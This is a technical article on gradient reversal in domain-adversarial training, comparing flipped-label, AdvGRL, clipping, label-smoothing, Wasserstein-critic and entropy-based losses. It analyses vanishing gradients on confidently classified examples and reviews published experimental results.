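A related concern arose earlier with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates artificial images and a classifier learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make the classifier fail, much as a feature extractor is with a reversal layer. Ganin and colleagues mention that the inventors of GANs had encountered "saturating sigmoids" early in training, when the two kinds of data are still very different. They note that the GAN remedy, a different loss for the generator, would also work for their method,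 though they kept the reversal layer.

Easley and Farquhar describe a slightly different problem from sigmoids saturating at the start of training. When the classifier recognises every example with the same confidence, the whole reversed gradient is small, and a larger λ can compensate unless the gradient is zero. But when it recognises some examples much more confidently than others, the gradient may be large enough overall and still come almost entirely from the wrong examples.

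Easley and Farquhar observed that gradient reversal worked less well for them than alternating between training a classifier and training the model, and they offer their argument about gradient sizes as a possible explanation. They give no figures for this comparison, and the two procedures differ in several ways. In the alternating version, the classifier trains until its loss falls below a threshold before the model changes, and the model then trains on a different loss. Either difference could explain the result, so the observation is weak evidence for their argument.

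### When the conflict is mild

If the adversarial classifier is never confident, its errors can't differ much from example to example. If every p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest gradient is only 1.5 times the smallest. Successful adversarial training tends towards this state, because the feature extractor keeps removing the information the classifier has learned to use.

A classifier's accuracy can be close to chance even when it still recognises some examples with near certainty. Suppose it gives 10% of the examples a p of 0.998 and the other 90% a p of 0.5. Its accuracy is about 55%, which looks like a nearly complete erasure, but the 10% it recognises get a gradient about 200 times smaller than the rest. The conflict does the most harm in this case, because the examples that still leak information have the least effect on training.

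How far the typical examples move also depends on how the feature extractor represents the information. The three points in the example moved independently, but in a real network all representations depend on the same weights. A linear classifier with two classes pushes all examples of one class in the same direction, so the ambiguous ones can move the typical ones with them. Suppose the classifier recognises photographs from one camera by a blue tint, strong in some and faint in others. The faintly tinted photographs produce a large gradient, which weakens the features that respond to blue and so hides the origin of the strongly tinted photographs too.

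Now suppose that a tenth of the photographs also carry a small watermark, and that the classifier recognises all of these with near certainty. The weights that detect the watermark respond only when it is present, so only the watermarked photographs can change them. Those photographs are saturated, so their gradients are close to zero, and the large gradients from the other photographs do nothing to remove the watermark from the representation. Sharing the error between the classifier and the feature extractor is therefore most harmful when typical examples can be recognised by something that ambiguous examples lack.

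### Why overlap matters

There is a good theoretical defence of the unequal weighting, at least for a classifier that is as accurate as possible. At a given representation r, let s be the density of source examples and t the density of target examples. The best possible domain classifier outputs the fraction of examples at that point that come from the source, s/(s + t). Putting this into the cross-entropy loss gives

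average source loss + average target loss = 2 ln 2 − 2 JSD

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

JSD = ½ (average of ln(2s/(s + t)) over source examples) + ½ (average of ln(2t/(s + t)) over target examples)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they don't overlap at all. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) starts its analysis of GANs from the link between this divergence and the loss of an optimal classifier. Because of this link, a feature extractor that raises the loss of an optimal classifier reduces the divergence between the domains. The factors 1 − p are exactly the weights that gradient descent on this divergence requires.

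Typical examples have small gradients individually, but these add up. Where source examples outnumber target examples by 403 to 1, the best classifier gives a score of ln 403, or about 6. Each source example then has an error of 0.0025, as in the table above, and the 403 errors sum to 0.998, the same as the error of the one target example. With the best classifier, the two domains receive equal and opposite total pushes at every point. Each domain's total is proportional to st/(s + t), which is large only where both domains are common.

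The size of the conflict therefore depends on how far the domains overlap. Suppose the representations in each domain are normally distributed with the same spread, and the classifier is optimal. The calculation below compares an example at the centre of its domain with the average for the whole domain.

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Examples misclassified | Error 1 − p at the centre | Average error 1 − p |
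|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.00034 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.000000015 | 0.0021 |

At a distance of 1, the central example gets nearly the average gradient. At 4, it gets a hundredth of the average, and at 6, practically nothing. Most of the gradient that remains at 6 comes from rare examples near or beyond the boundary. Only about one example in 740 falls on the wrong side at that distance, so most batches of a hundred or so contain none.

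### When the domains don't overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou prove that this progression can end with a smooth classifier that has perfect accuracy and a slope of exactly zero at every example. Such a classifier exists whenever the two distributions occupy separate regions with a gap between them. To construct one, they surround each region with a buffer a third as wide as the gap, then let the classifier output exactly 1 throughout one buffered region and exactly 0 throughout the other. Moving an example slightly in any direction doesn't change the classifier's output, so the gradient for the generator is zero.

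The regions don't even need to be separate. The result also holds almost everywhere if both distributions lie on thin surfaces that cross without lining up, like two curves on a sheet of paper that meet at a few points. Arjovsky and Bottou show that a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a large image can produce only such a thin surface. They also prove a bound for classifiers that are merely close to perfect. If the classifier's output and slope together differ from those of the perfect classifier by less than ε, the length of the generator's gradient is less than

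M × ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to changes in its weights. As the classifier improves, ε goes to zero and the gradient goes with it. A poor classifier, on the other hand, gives a poor estimate of the divergence, so the generator must learn from either an inaccurate gradient or a vanishing one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, extend the bound to domain-adversarial networks. They point out that λ can't help when the domains don't overlap, because the gradient of the divergence is zero and multiplying it by λ still gives zero. Their proof keeps the original bound's condition that the two sets of representations are separate or lie on thin surfaces. That condition is less certain to hold for these networks than for a GAN, because a feature extractor usually compresses a large input into a shorter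 list of numbers, while a GAN's generator expands a short list into a larger output.

Zhang and colleagues call two further assumptions behind this theory unrealistic, that data is unlimited and that the classifier can take any form. Limited data makes the problem worse, because two finite samples almost never contain exactly the same point, so a flexible enough classifier can separate them perfectly even if they come from the same distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two identical normal distributions in many dimensions have a true divergence of 0, but the divergence between samples from them is, with high probability, at its maximum of ln 2. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, a 2017 paper, likewise argues that training on a finite sample inevitably makes gradients vanish.

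Dropping the second assumption has the opposite effect. A real domain classifier has a few layers and changes a little at each step while the representations it classifies also change, so it may never come close to perfect. Experiments are needed to measure how often the gradient vanishes, since the theorems prove only that it can.

### Evidence from training

Arjovsky and Bottou measured the effect in GANs. They trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new classifier from scratch against it. The classifier sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already very good. As the classifier trained, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations. This confirms the theory for a classifier with a long head start,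 which a classifier doesn't get with a reversal layer because it and the feature extractor both change at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the gradient of the adversarial loss during domain-adversarial training on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The gradient oscillated strongly throughout training, more than it faded. In runs where the classifier took five steps for every step of the feature extractor, the training curves were also unstable, especially in the middle and late stages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the oscillation to an overconfident classifier. Saturation could well contribute, by producing long periods of small gradients and a burst whenever the classifier makes a confident mistake, but their plot adds up the gradients and so can't show which examples they came from.

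*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes gradient reversal as the saturating option and notes that its gradient tends to be smaller early in training than that of the usual GAN alternative. Replacing gradient reversal made training more stable in some initial experiments, but the paper gives no figures for this and encourages practitioners to try both.

*Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, cites earlier work that limited the gradient's maximum value because a large gradient from an outlier had made training with a reversal layer unstable. This fits the other half of Easley and Farquhar's argument, since an outlier is often an example that the classifier gets badly wrong. But the error 1 − p can never exceed 1, so a very large gradient also requires a classifier whose score changes steeply with the representation. Limiting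 the largest gradients also does not enlarge the smallest ones.

The most serious challenge to the argument is a case where researchers wanted typical examples to have less influence. In *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018), Saito, Ushiku and colleagues adapted an object detector for photographs to work on clip art. Whole images in the two domains differ in layout, background and number of objects as well as in style. The researchers argue that forcing the most dissimilar images to match would damage the features the detector needs, and that adaptation should concentrate on target images that already resemble the source.

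They therefore replaced the domain classifier's cross-entropy with focal loss, which multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ, and set γ to 5. In the three-point example above, this would raise the ratio of the misclassified example's gradient to the typical example's from 356 to about 800 trillion. In effect, training ignores typical examples. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, was 27.8 without adaptation. It fell to 25.6 with a reversal layer and ordinary cross-entropy, but rose to 36.4 with focal loss, which gives typical examples even less influence.

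The change of loss also affected how the classifier learned, so the gain may not come only from the feature extractor's gradients. Even so, the result counts against a general rule that typical examples need the most correction. Whether they do depends on the purpose of the training. In domain adaptation, the only reason to hide the domain is to improve accuracy on the target, and some differences between domains may be worth keeping. But Saito and colleagues expect full matching to work well when only the appearance of objects changes, for example with the weather, and that is the setting where Li and colleagues gave recognisable images more weight. When the purpose is to hide a person's gender or remove dangerous knowledge, the examples that the classifier recognises most easily leak the most information, so they can't be left uncorrected.

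## Giving recognisable examples a larger gradient

Typical examples get a small gradient because the feature extractor is trained on the classifier's loss. The most direct remedy is to give the feature extractor a separate loss. The classifier is still trained to predict the true labels, while the feature extractor is trained to make the classifier predict the wrong ones.

### The flipped-label loss

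With two classes, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1 − p. The cross-entropy for the wrong label is therefore

−ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + e^m)

and its slope with respect to the margin m is

e^m / (1 + e^m) = p

Gradient descent on this loss lowers the margin, as reversal does. But the pull on the margin, meaning the size of this slope, is p, while reversal with λ = 1 gives a pull of 1 − p. The two are equal at the classifier's boundary, where p is 0.5. Beyond that they favour opposite examples, and flipped labels pull hardest on the ones the classifier recognises best. (The formula also works with more than two classes, though it leaves open which wrong class the classifier should predict.)

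In the frozen-classifier example above, the typical example starts at a margin of 6. Flipped labels bring it to the boundary in 14 steps, while reversal takes about 820. Over 820 steps, reversal moved the misclassified example to a score of about −412, while flipped labels would move it only to about −6. Flipped labels still move it away from the boundary, because their loss keeps falling as the classifier's answer becomes more wrong.

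The usual implementation needs two losses. One updates the classifier with the true labels, and the other updates the feature extractor with the flipped labels while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Otherwise, the second loss would train the classifier to predict the wrong labels. In principle, a reversal layer could produce the same gradients in a single backward pass by multiplying each example's reversed gradient by that example's e^m. Since p / (1 − p) = e^m, this makes the gradient proportional to p instead of 1 − p.

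Flipping the labels can make the two domains' total pulls very unequal. In the earlier case of 403 source examples to one target example, with an optimal classifier, reversal gave the two domains equal total pulls. With flipped labels, the source examples' pulls add up to 402, and the target example's is 0.0025. The updates therefore no longer follow the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the theoretical defence of reversal doesn't apply to them.

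### From image generators to domain adaptation

The flipped-label loss comes from GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). Their theoretical analysis treats training as a minimax game, with the same opposed objectives as a reversal layer. But *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) explains that maximising the log-probability of "real" works better in practice than minimising the log-probability of "generated", because the classifier is so confident early in training. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax version as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse.

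Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, brought the flipped loss to domain adaptation. They raise the same concern about reversal early in training, and add that flipped labels give a stronger gradient with the same fixed points. Their method, ADDA, also differs from a domain-adversarial network in using separate feature extractors for source and target data. It first trains the source extractor and a label predictor on labelled source data, then freezes both. The target extractor starts as a copy of the source extractor and learns to make the domain classifier mistake target representations for source ones. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024), which follows the same design, points out that the label predictor never trains on target data. At test time, it receives the target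 extractor's output.

Tzeng and colleagues warn that flipped labels lead to oscillation when both domains' representations can change, which is why the source side is frozen. Once the feature extractor has made the classifier wrong about every example, the classifier only has to reverse its predictions to be right about every example, and the feature extractor then has to start again in the other direction.

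Serieys and Cherif (2020), in *Adversarial domain adaptation without gradient reversal layer*, ignored this warning, apparently without harm. Their method, NoGRL, keeps a single feature extractor for both domains and replaces the reversed gradient with a "confusion loss", the domain loss computed with fake domain labels. This loss affects only the feature extractor.

Both groups tested their methods on digits. USPS is a collection of handwritten digits similar to MNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target domain. The first three columns of results come from Tzeng and colleagues, and the last two come from Serieys and Cherif, who reran gradient reversal on their own network.

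| Source → target | No adaptation | Reversal | ADDA | Reversal, run again | NoGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 75.2 | 77.1 | 89.4 | 82 | 95.3 |
| USPS → MNIST | 57.1 | 73.0 | 90.1 | 72.2 | 97.2 |
| House numbers → MNIST | 60.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 84.7 |

These are large gains, up to 25 percentage points, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the flip. ADDA also uses separate feature extractors for the two domains and trains in stages. Its advantage on house numbers is only about two points, and the reversal figure for that comparison comes from the paper by Ganin and colleagues.

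NoGRL changed the weighting of the losses. Serieys and Cherif multiply the label loss by α and the two adversarial losses by 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10t))

and t is the fraction of training completed. Relative to the label loss, the adversarial losses therefore have a weight of e^(−10t). This is 1 at the start, 0.37 after a tenth of training and less than 0.01 at the halfway point. Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule does the opposite, starting at zero and rising to full strength. The new schedule concentrates on matching the domains first and on the digits afterwards, and Serieys and Cherif themselves name this separation as their main motivation. It may also be why the oscillation did no visible damage, since the contest is practically over by the middle of training.

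Serieys and Cherif report no run with flipped labels and the old weighting, or with reversal and the new one, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from flipping the labels. They also started with VGG-16, a large network already trained on photographs, but their figures for no adaptation are identical to those of Tzeng and colleagues, who used a much smaller network. It is therefore unclear how well VGG-16 would have done without any adaptation.

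ADDA's results on other data are weaker. In a comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it averages 87.3% on the Office photographs, slightly above the 86.5% for reversal. On Rotating MNIST, where the source digits are rotated by up to 45 degrees and seven target domains cover the rest of the circle, it averages 40.3%, below both reversal (52.1%) and a network without adaptation (45.0%). A larger gradient on recognisable examples evidently doesn't help if it moves them to the wrong place, though here too the flip is only one of several differences.

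All of these experiments measure accuracy on the main task. None reports the size of the gradient for individual examples, or trains a post-hoc probe to check whether typical examples became harder to recognise. They show that methods with flipped labels can work very well, but not that the methods work for the reason we would expect from Easley and Farquhar's argument.

### A separate reversal weight for each example

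Li and colleagues kept the reversal layer and changed its weight instead. In their adversarial gradient reversal layer, or AdvGRL, the weight depends on the domain classifier's loss L = −ln p on the example:

λ = min(1/L, 30) if L < 0.63

λ = 1 otherwise

The layer still needs only one backward pass, and the classifier's own update stays the same. The reversed gradient contains the factor 1 − p, and the loss L = −ln p is close to 1 − p when p is close to 1. Dividing the gradient by L therefore almost cancels that factor, leaving a value close to 1. The cap of 30 prevents the weight from growing without limit as the loss approaches zero.

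| p | Pull with reversal | Pull with flipped labels | Pull with AdvGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.07 |

At p = 0.9, AdvGRL nearly restores a constant pull. The cap takes effect at a p of about 0.967, and from there the pull shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, as with ordinary reversal. At p = 0.99 it is 0.3. The method therefore helps most with moderately recognisable examples and least with the extreme ones, which, by the argument about gradient sizes, need it most. Even so, multiplying their gradient by 30 is a large improvement. In the frozen-classifier example, the typical example would reach the boundary in 34 steps. Misclassified examples keep the full pull that reversal gives them.

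Li and colleagues say they calculated the threshold of 0.63 as the average loss on one source and one target example, with the classifier giving the right domain a probability of 0.7 in both cases. But that loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The result is 0.63 if the outputs 0.7 and 0.3 are treated as scores and put through the sigmoid function a second time. With a threshold of 0.63, the larger weight applies to every example with p above about 0.53, which is nearly everything the classifier gets right.

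They tested the layer on an object detector for street scenes. The source was Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from a car in clear weather, and the target was the same scenes with simulated fog. One domain classifier took the representation of the whole image as input, and another took the representations of individual objects. Some runs also had a regulariser, an extra loss to keep the clear and foggy representations close together, which used a third version of the scenes with artificial rain. The scores are mean average precision on the foggy validation images.

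| Training | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 23.41 | – |
| Ordinary reversal, λ = 1 | 38.43 | 41.97 |
| AdvGRL | 40.23 | 42.34 |

This is the clearest comparison of gradient sizes among the methods here, because the two rows with a reversal layer differ only in that layer's weight. AdvGRL gained 1.8 points on its own but only 0.37 on top of the regulariser. Even the larger gain is modest compared with the 15 points that ordinary reversal gained over no adaptation.

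It is also fragile. With the regulariser, Li and colleagues tried three other combinations of cap and threshold. Lowering the cap to 10 gave 38.83, lowering the threshold to 0.54 gave 39.38, and lowering both gave 40.47, all below the 41.97 of ordinary reversal. Yet the new threshold affects only examples with p between about 0.53 and 0.58, reducing their weight from at most 1.85 to 1. That seems too small a change to lower the result by three points. Random variation between training runs is a likelier explanation, and if it can produce a difference of three points, it can also produce one of 0.37 or 1.8.

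### Limiting the largest gradients

The methods above make small gradients larger. Clipping, which researchers have used in speech synthesis, deals with the outliers at the opposite end.

*Learning to Speak Fluently in a Foreign Language* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes a system meant to make an English speaker's voice speak Spanish or Mandarin. It converts text into a sequence of representations and uses a reversal layer to remove speaker information from each one. In the hardest setting, the training data had one speaker per language, so anything that revealed the language also revealed the speaker. Some parts of the text, such as sounds typical of one language, made the classifier's gradients unstable. Zhang and colleagues limited these gradients by clipping them at the reversal layer, with a setting of 0.5.

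Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit and leaves the others unchanged. In the three-point example above, the gradients had lengths of 0.0055, 0.844 and 1.970. Clipping each example separately at 0.5 shortens the second and third to 0.5. The ratio between the largest and the smallest falls from 356 to about 90, so outliers have less influence on the direction of the update. Clipping the total gradient of the batch would not change the ratio, because it shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor.

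A classifier that easily recognises language-specific sounds should send back very small gradients, so it is slightly puzzling that these sounds cause large ones. The paper contains no explanation, but perhaps the large gradients arise just after the feature extractor changes, when the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

When the system was trained with the speaker classifier, listeners rated the similarity of the English voice speaking Mandarin at 3.85 or 3.60 out of 5, depending on how the system encoded the text. Without the classifier, the transfer failed so plainly that Zhang, Weiss and colleagues didn't run a listening test. This supports using adversarial training, but they report no run that used the classifier without clipping.

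Jung and Kim used the technique in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, with a limit of 0.1. Six listeners gave their system 3.33 for similarity to the speaker and 3.04 for naturalness, compared with 2.38 and 2.17 for a system without adversarial training. Again, the systems differ in whether they have a speaker classifier, so the scores don't show how much clipping helped. Clipping is an easy precaution and may well have been necessary in both papers, but the evidence for it is the researchers' experience rather than a measurement.

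### Softer labels for the classifier

Another way to avoid saturation is to stop the classifier from becoming so confident. Environment label smoothing, the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the hard domain labels of 1 and 0 with softer ones such as 0.9 and 0.1. If γ is the value for the true domain, the classifier's loss with two domains is

−γ ln p − (1 − γ) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to the margin is p − γ, so the loss is lowest at p = γ. With γ = 0.9, the loss rises when p goes above 0.9, so training the classifier pushes p back down towards 0.9.

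Label smoothing keeps p away from 1, but it doesn't by itself give typical examples a larger gradient. The classifier and the feature extractor still share one error, because the reversal layer passes back the reversed gradient of the smoothed loss. The pull on the margin becomes γ − p, which vanishes on the examples that the classifier has learned best. With γ = 0.9, the pull is zero for an example at p = 0.9, 0.3 for an ambiguous one at p = 0.6 and 0.8 for a misclassified one at p = 0.1. Above p = 0.9 it changes sign, and the feature extractor learns to make the example easier to recognise.

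Zhang, Wang and colleagues do argue that smoothing relieves vanishing gradients. Their first reason is that it amounts to mixing the two domains, so that each contains a little of the other and they overlap. That is true, but while the original domains remain separate, the amount of overlap depends only on γ. Moving the representations doesn't change it, so the divergence between the mixtures has no slope to follow. Their second reason is a version of the earlier bound for nearly perfect classifiers. With smoothing, the bound no longer shrinks to zero as the classifier improves, but to

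2(1 − γ)M

where M has the same meaning as before. This is only an upper bound. A gradient of zero satisfies it too, and zero is what the best smoothed classifier sends back for separate domains, because it gives every example a p of exactly γ.

A variant that fits the argument better would train the classifier on smoothed labels but send the feature extractor the reversed gradient of the ordinary loss. A typical example at p = 0.9 would then get a gradient of size 0.1 instead of 0, which is still small but 40 times the size at p = 0.9975.

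Smoothing seems to make training more stable. On PACS, the adversarial loss's gradient fluctuated less with smoothing, and accuracy on the target rose more steadily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that γ doesn't need careful tuning. A schedule that starts at 1 and falls steadily to one divided by the number of domains did about as well as the best fixed value, even though the labels contain no information about the domain by the end of that schedule.

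Accuracy rose slightly but consistently on the main image benchmarks. The average over the six pairs of Office datasets rose from 86.5% to 87.7%. On PACS it rose from 86.1% to 87.5%, but ordinary training without an adversary already scored 87.2%, so smoothing mostly recovered accuracy that adversarial training had lost.

A mistake in the averaging inflates the most striking result, an increase from 52.1% to 62.1% on Rotating MNIST. The 62.1% average includes accuracy on the source domain, which is 98.4%, and the averages for the other methods don't. Over the seven target domains alone, smoothing raises the average from 52.2% to 56.9%. The gain of nearly five points is still worthwhile, but it leaves the method just behind a competitor at 57.1% that the paper says the method beats.

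Another experiment suggests where the benefit comes from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues divided the PACS training images into two "domains" at random and trained against those labels. Smoothing again beat ordinary reversal by a large margin. Here it must have helped by limiting the damage from a classifier that was memorising meaningless labels, because a random split leaves no real difference between domains to erase.

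### A critic without probabilities

The errors p and 1 − p both come from turning a score into a probability. Adding the two objectives for the feature extractor removes them:

ln p − ln(1 − p) = m

Reversal minimises the first term, and flipping the labels minimises the second. Their sum is the margin, which has a slope of 1 for every example, however recognisable it is. In the frozen-classifier example, this constant slope would bring the typical example to the boundary in 12 steps.

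Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, apply the same idea to the classifier's own training. They replace the domain classifier with a critic, a network that gives each representation a score f(r) and never converts it to a probability. The critic learns to maximise

average f(r) on source examples − average f(r) on target examples

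and the feature extractor learns to minimise the same quantity. Neither side's gradient contains an error that shrinks as the critic improves.

A critic could make this difference arbitrarily large by scaling up all its scores, so it needs a constraint. If f can't change by more than 1 when r moves a distance of 1, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance. If the two sets of representations were heaps of sand, this would be the average distance the grains travel under the most efficient plan for turning one heap into the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it keeps falling as the heaps move closer, even before they touch.

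Shen and colleagues enforce the constraint with a penalty on the critic,

(length of the slope of f − 1)²

which they calculate at the source and target representations and at random points on straight lines between them. The penalty pushes the slope towards a length of 1 at all of these places, so every example sends back a gradient of about the same size. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the best critic is a uniform slope from one centre to the other. Each example then gets a gradient of length 1, whether the centres are one standard deviation apart or six. With reversal and cross-entropy, the average error over the same range fell from 0.40 to 0.0021.

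The critic and the feature extractor have exactly opposite objectives here, as they do with a reversal layer. The conflict over gradient sizes therefore comes from the shape of cross-entropy, and not simply from giving both sides the same loss. This method takes more computing time, because the critic has to be close to its best for the distance estimate to be accurate, so it takes five steps for every step of the feature extractor. The penalty must apply only to the critic's steps.

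Shen and colleagues compared the critic against a reversal layer on the Amazon reviews and on Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. They also included two methods without an adversary. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many fixed functions of the representations, and correlation alignment matches how the entries of the representations vary together. The table gives average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains.

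| Method | Amazon reviews | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.84 | 85.44 |
| Reversal layer | 80.74 | 87.67 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.22 | 92.03 |
| Correlation alignment | 82.16 | 90.76 |
| Wasserstein critic | 82.43 | 92.74 |

The critic beat the reversal layer on all twelve pairs of review categories and on nine of the twelve pairs of photograph sources, with one tie. This is broader evidence than the digit experiments offer for flipped labels, and the networks were otherwise the same. But the figures are each method's best result from a search over its settings, so they are weak evidence of how it would do without labelled target data to guide the search. The critic's five steps per update could account for part of its advantage. On each dataset, one of the methods without an adversary came within a point of the critic, so much of the gain over reversal does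 not require an adversary.

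## Training for an uncertain classifier instead of a wrong one

Gradient reversal and flipped labels both train the feature extractor to make the adversarial classifier as confidently wrong as possible. But a confidently wrong classifier still separates the classes, so it can become correct just by reversing its answers. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues give the resulting oscillation as the reason for an earlier loss, which aims to make the classifier uncertain instead.

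With more classes, the classifier can be wrong in more ways. Li, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker-Invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training*, wanted to remove speakers' identities from representations of emotional speech. They argue that reversal may only lead the classifier to predict a different speaker with a similar voice, which still reveals a lot about who is speaking. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, compare two predictions for an example whose true class is the first of three: (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Reversal gives both the same loss, because the loss depends only on the true class's probability. But only the first prediction favours a class, making the third class about three times as likely as the second.

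This flaw matters only while the classifier lags behind the feature extractor. The best possible classifier assigns each class its true probability given the representation, so it can't be systematically wrong. Its average cross-entropy equals the average uncertainty of its predictions, so raising one raises the other. In practice, the classifier nearly always lags somewhat during training.

### Three losses that aim for uncertainty

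Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, train the feature extractor as if every domain were equally correct. If q_d is the probability that the classifier gives to domain d, and there are D domains, the loss is

−(1/D) × (sum of ln q_d over all domains)

With two domains this is the average of the losses for the true and the flipped label, −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to the margin, which gives the pull, is

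p − ½

This uniform target pulls hardest on the examples that the classifier recognises best and not at all on those at the boundary, as Easley and Farquhar's argument requires. When the classifier is wrong, the pull is negative and moves the example back towards the boundary.

Roy and Boddeti maximise the entropy of the classifier's prediction, −(sum of q ln q over all classes). Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the feature extractor minimises

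p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this with respect to p is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the margin m. Since p itself changes with m at a rate of p(1 − p), the pull is

p(1 − p)m

With negative entropy, the ideal answer is again 0.5, but the gradient shrinks when the classifier is very confident. It peaks at about 0.22, when p is 0.82, and equals pm times the gradient from reversal. The two losses differ because they measure the distance between the prediction and a uniform one in opposite directions. As p approaches 1, the uniform target's loss grows without limit, while negative entropy levels off at zero and has almost no slope.

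Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, use ordinary cross-entropy, but with the opposite of whatever the classifier currently predicts as the label. When the classifier is right, this is the flipped-label loss, with a pull of p. When it is wrong, the opposite of its prediction is the true label, and the pull is −(1 − p). (The paper calls this "label flip" and calls the ordinary flipped-label loss "standard GAN", which is easy to misread.)

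The table gives the pull of each loss. A positive pull lowers the margin, and a negative one raises it.

| p | Reversal (λ = 1) | Flipped labels | Uniform target | Maximum entropy | Opposite of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | ±0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.90 |

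The top row shows how well each loss corrects typical examples, and the bottom row shows its effect on misclassified ones. Reversal fails on both. Flipped labels correct typical examples but still weakly push misclassified ones further away. Maximum entropy brings misclassified examples back but hardly moves typical ones. Only the uniform target and the opposite of the prediction do well on both. With the opposite of the prediction, however, examples keep crossing the boundary instead of settling there, because the pull jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at that point.

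In the frozen-classifier example, the uniform target reduces the typical example's margin from 6 to 1, where p is 0.73, in 24 steps. Maximum entropy takes about 177 steps, and reversal takes more than 800. When the target is the opposite of the prediction, the example reaches the boundary as fast as with flipped labels and then stays within about a quarter of a unit of it.

Roy and Boddeti point out that the feature extractor's entropy loss doesn't contain the true label, so the feature extractor can also train on examples whose private attribute nobody has recorded. The other two losses share this advantage. The classifier still needs some labelled examples.

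*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) combines the two aims by using both an entropy loss and a term that lowers the true class's probability. The two terms work together while the classifier is right, but against each other once it is wrong.

### Mixed results with the uniform target

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues tested the uniform target on the Office photographs. They then trained a probe, a support vector machine, on 160 images to distinguish Amazon product pictures from webcam images. It was 99% accurate on representations from the original network and 56% accurate, close to chance, on those from the adapted one. A probe trained on more images might have been more accurate.

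The benefit to object recognition was smaller. With three labelled target images per category, average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.1%. For categories with no labelled target images, it rose from 62.0% to 64.8%. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues did not run the same experiments with a reversal layer.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared the two approaches on a problem where hiding the domain is harder. They took small images of ten kinds of object and made 95% of the images grey in five classes and 5% grey in the other five, so a network could use colour as a clue to the class. The test images had no such pattern.

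| Training | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 88.5% |
| Uniform target | 83.8% |
| Reversal with gradient projection | 84.1% |

Both adversarial methods did more harm than good, and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error. They also didn't hide the domain well, since a support vector machine still distinguished colour from grey with 78.2% accuracy after adversarial training, down from 99.0%. Wang, Qinami and colleagues also found that even a network trained only on colour images has features that separate colour from grey with 82% accuracy. Features that help to recognise objects apparently also reveal whether an image is in colour, and changing the loss can't prevent that.

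### Does maximum entropy hide more?

Roy and Boddeti freeze the representation after training and then train a new classifier to recover the hidden attribute. On artificial data with four clusters, it was 63% accurate after entropy training and 70% accurate after training with the reversal objective. On photographs of faces lit from five directions, it identified the direction 40.2% of the time after entropy training, against 57% for the reversal objective. Both representations identified the person with 89% accuracy. (The reversal figures for the faces come from an earlier paper by other researchers.)

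The result for gender in census records is less informative. The new classifier was 65.5% accurate after entropy training and 67.7% accurate after reversal, but about two thirds of the people in these records are men, so always guessing "man" would be about as accurate.

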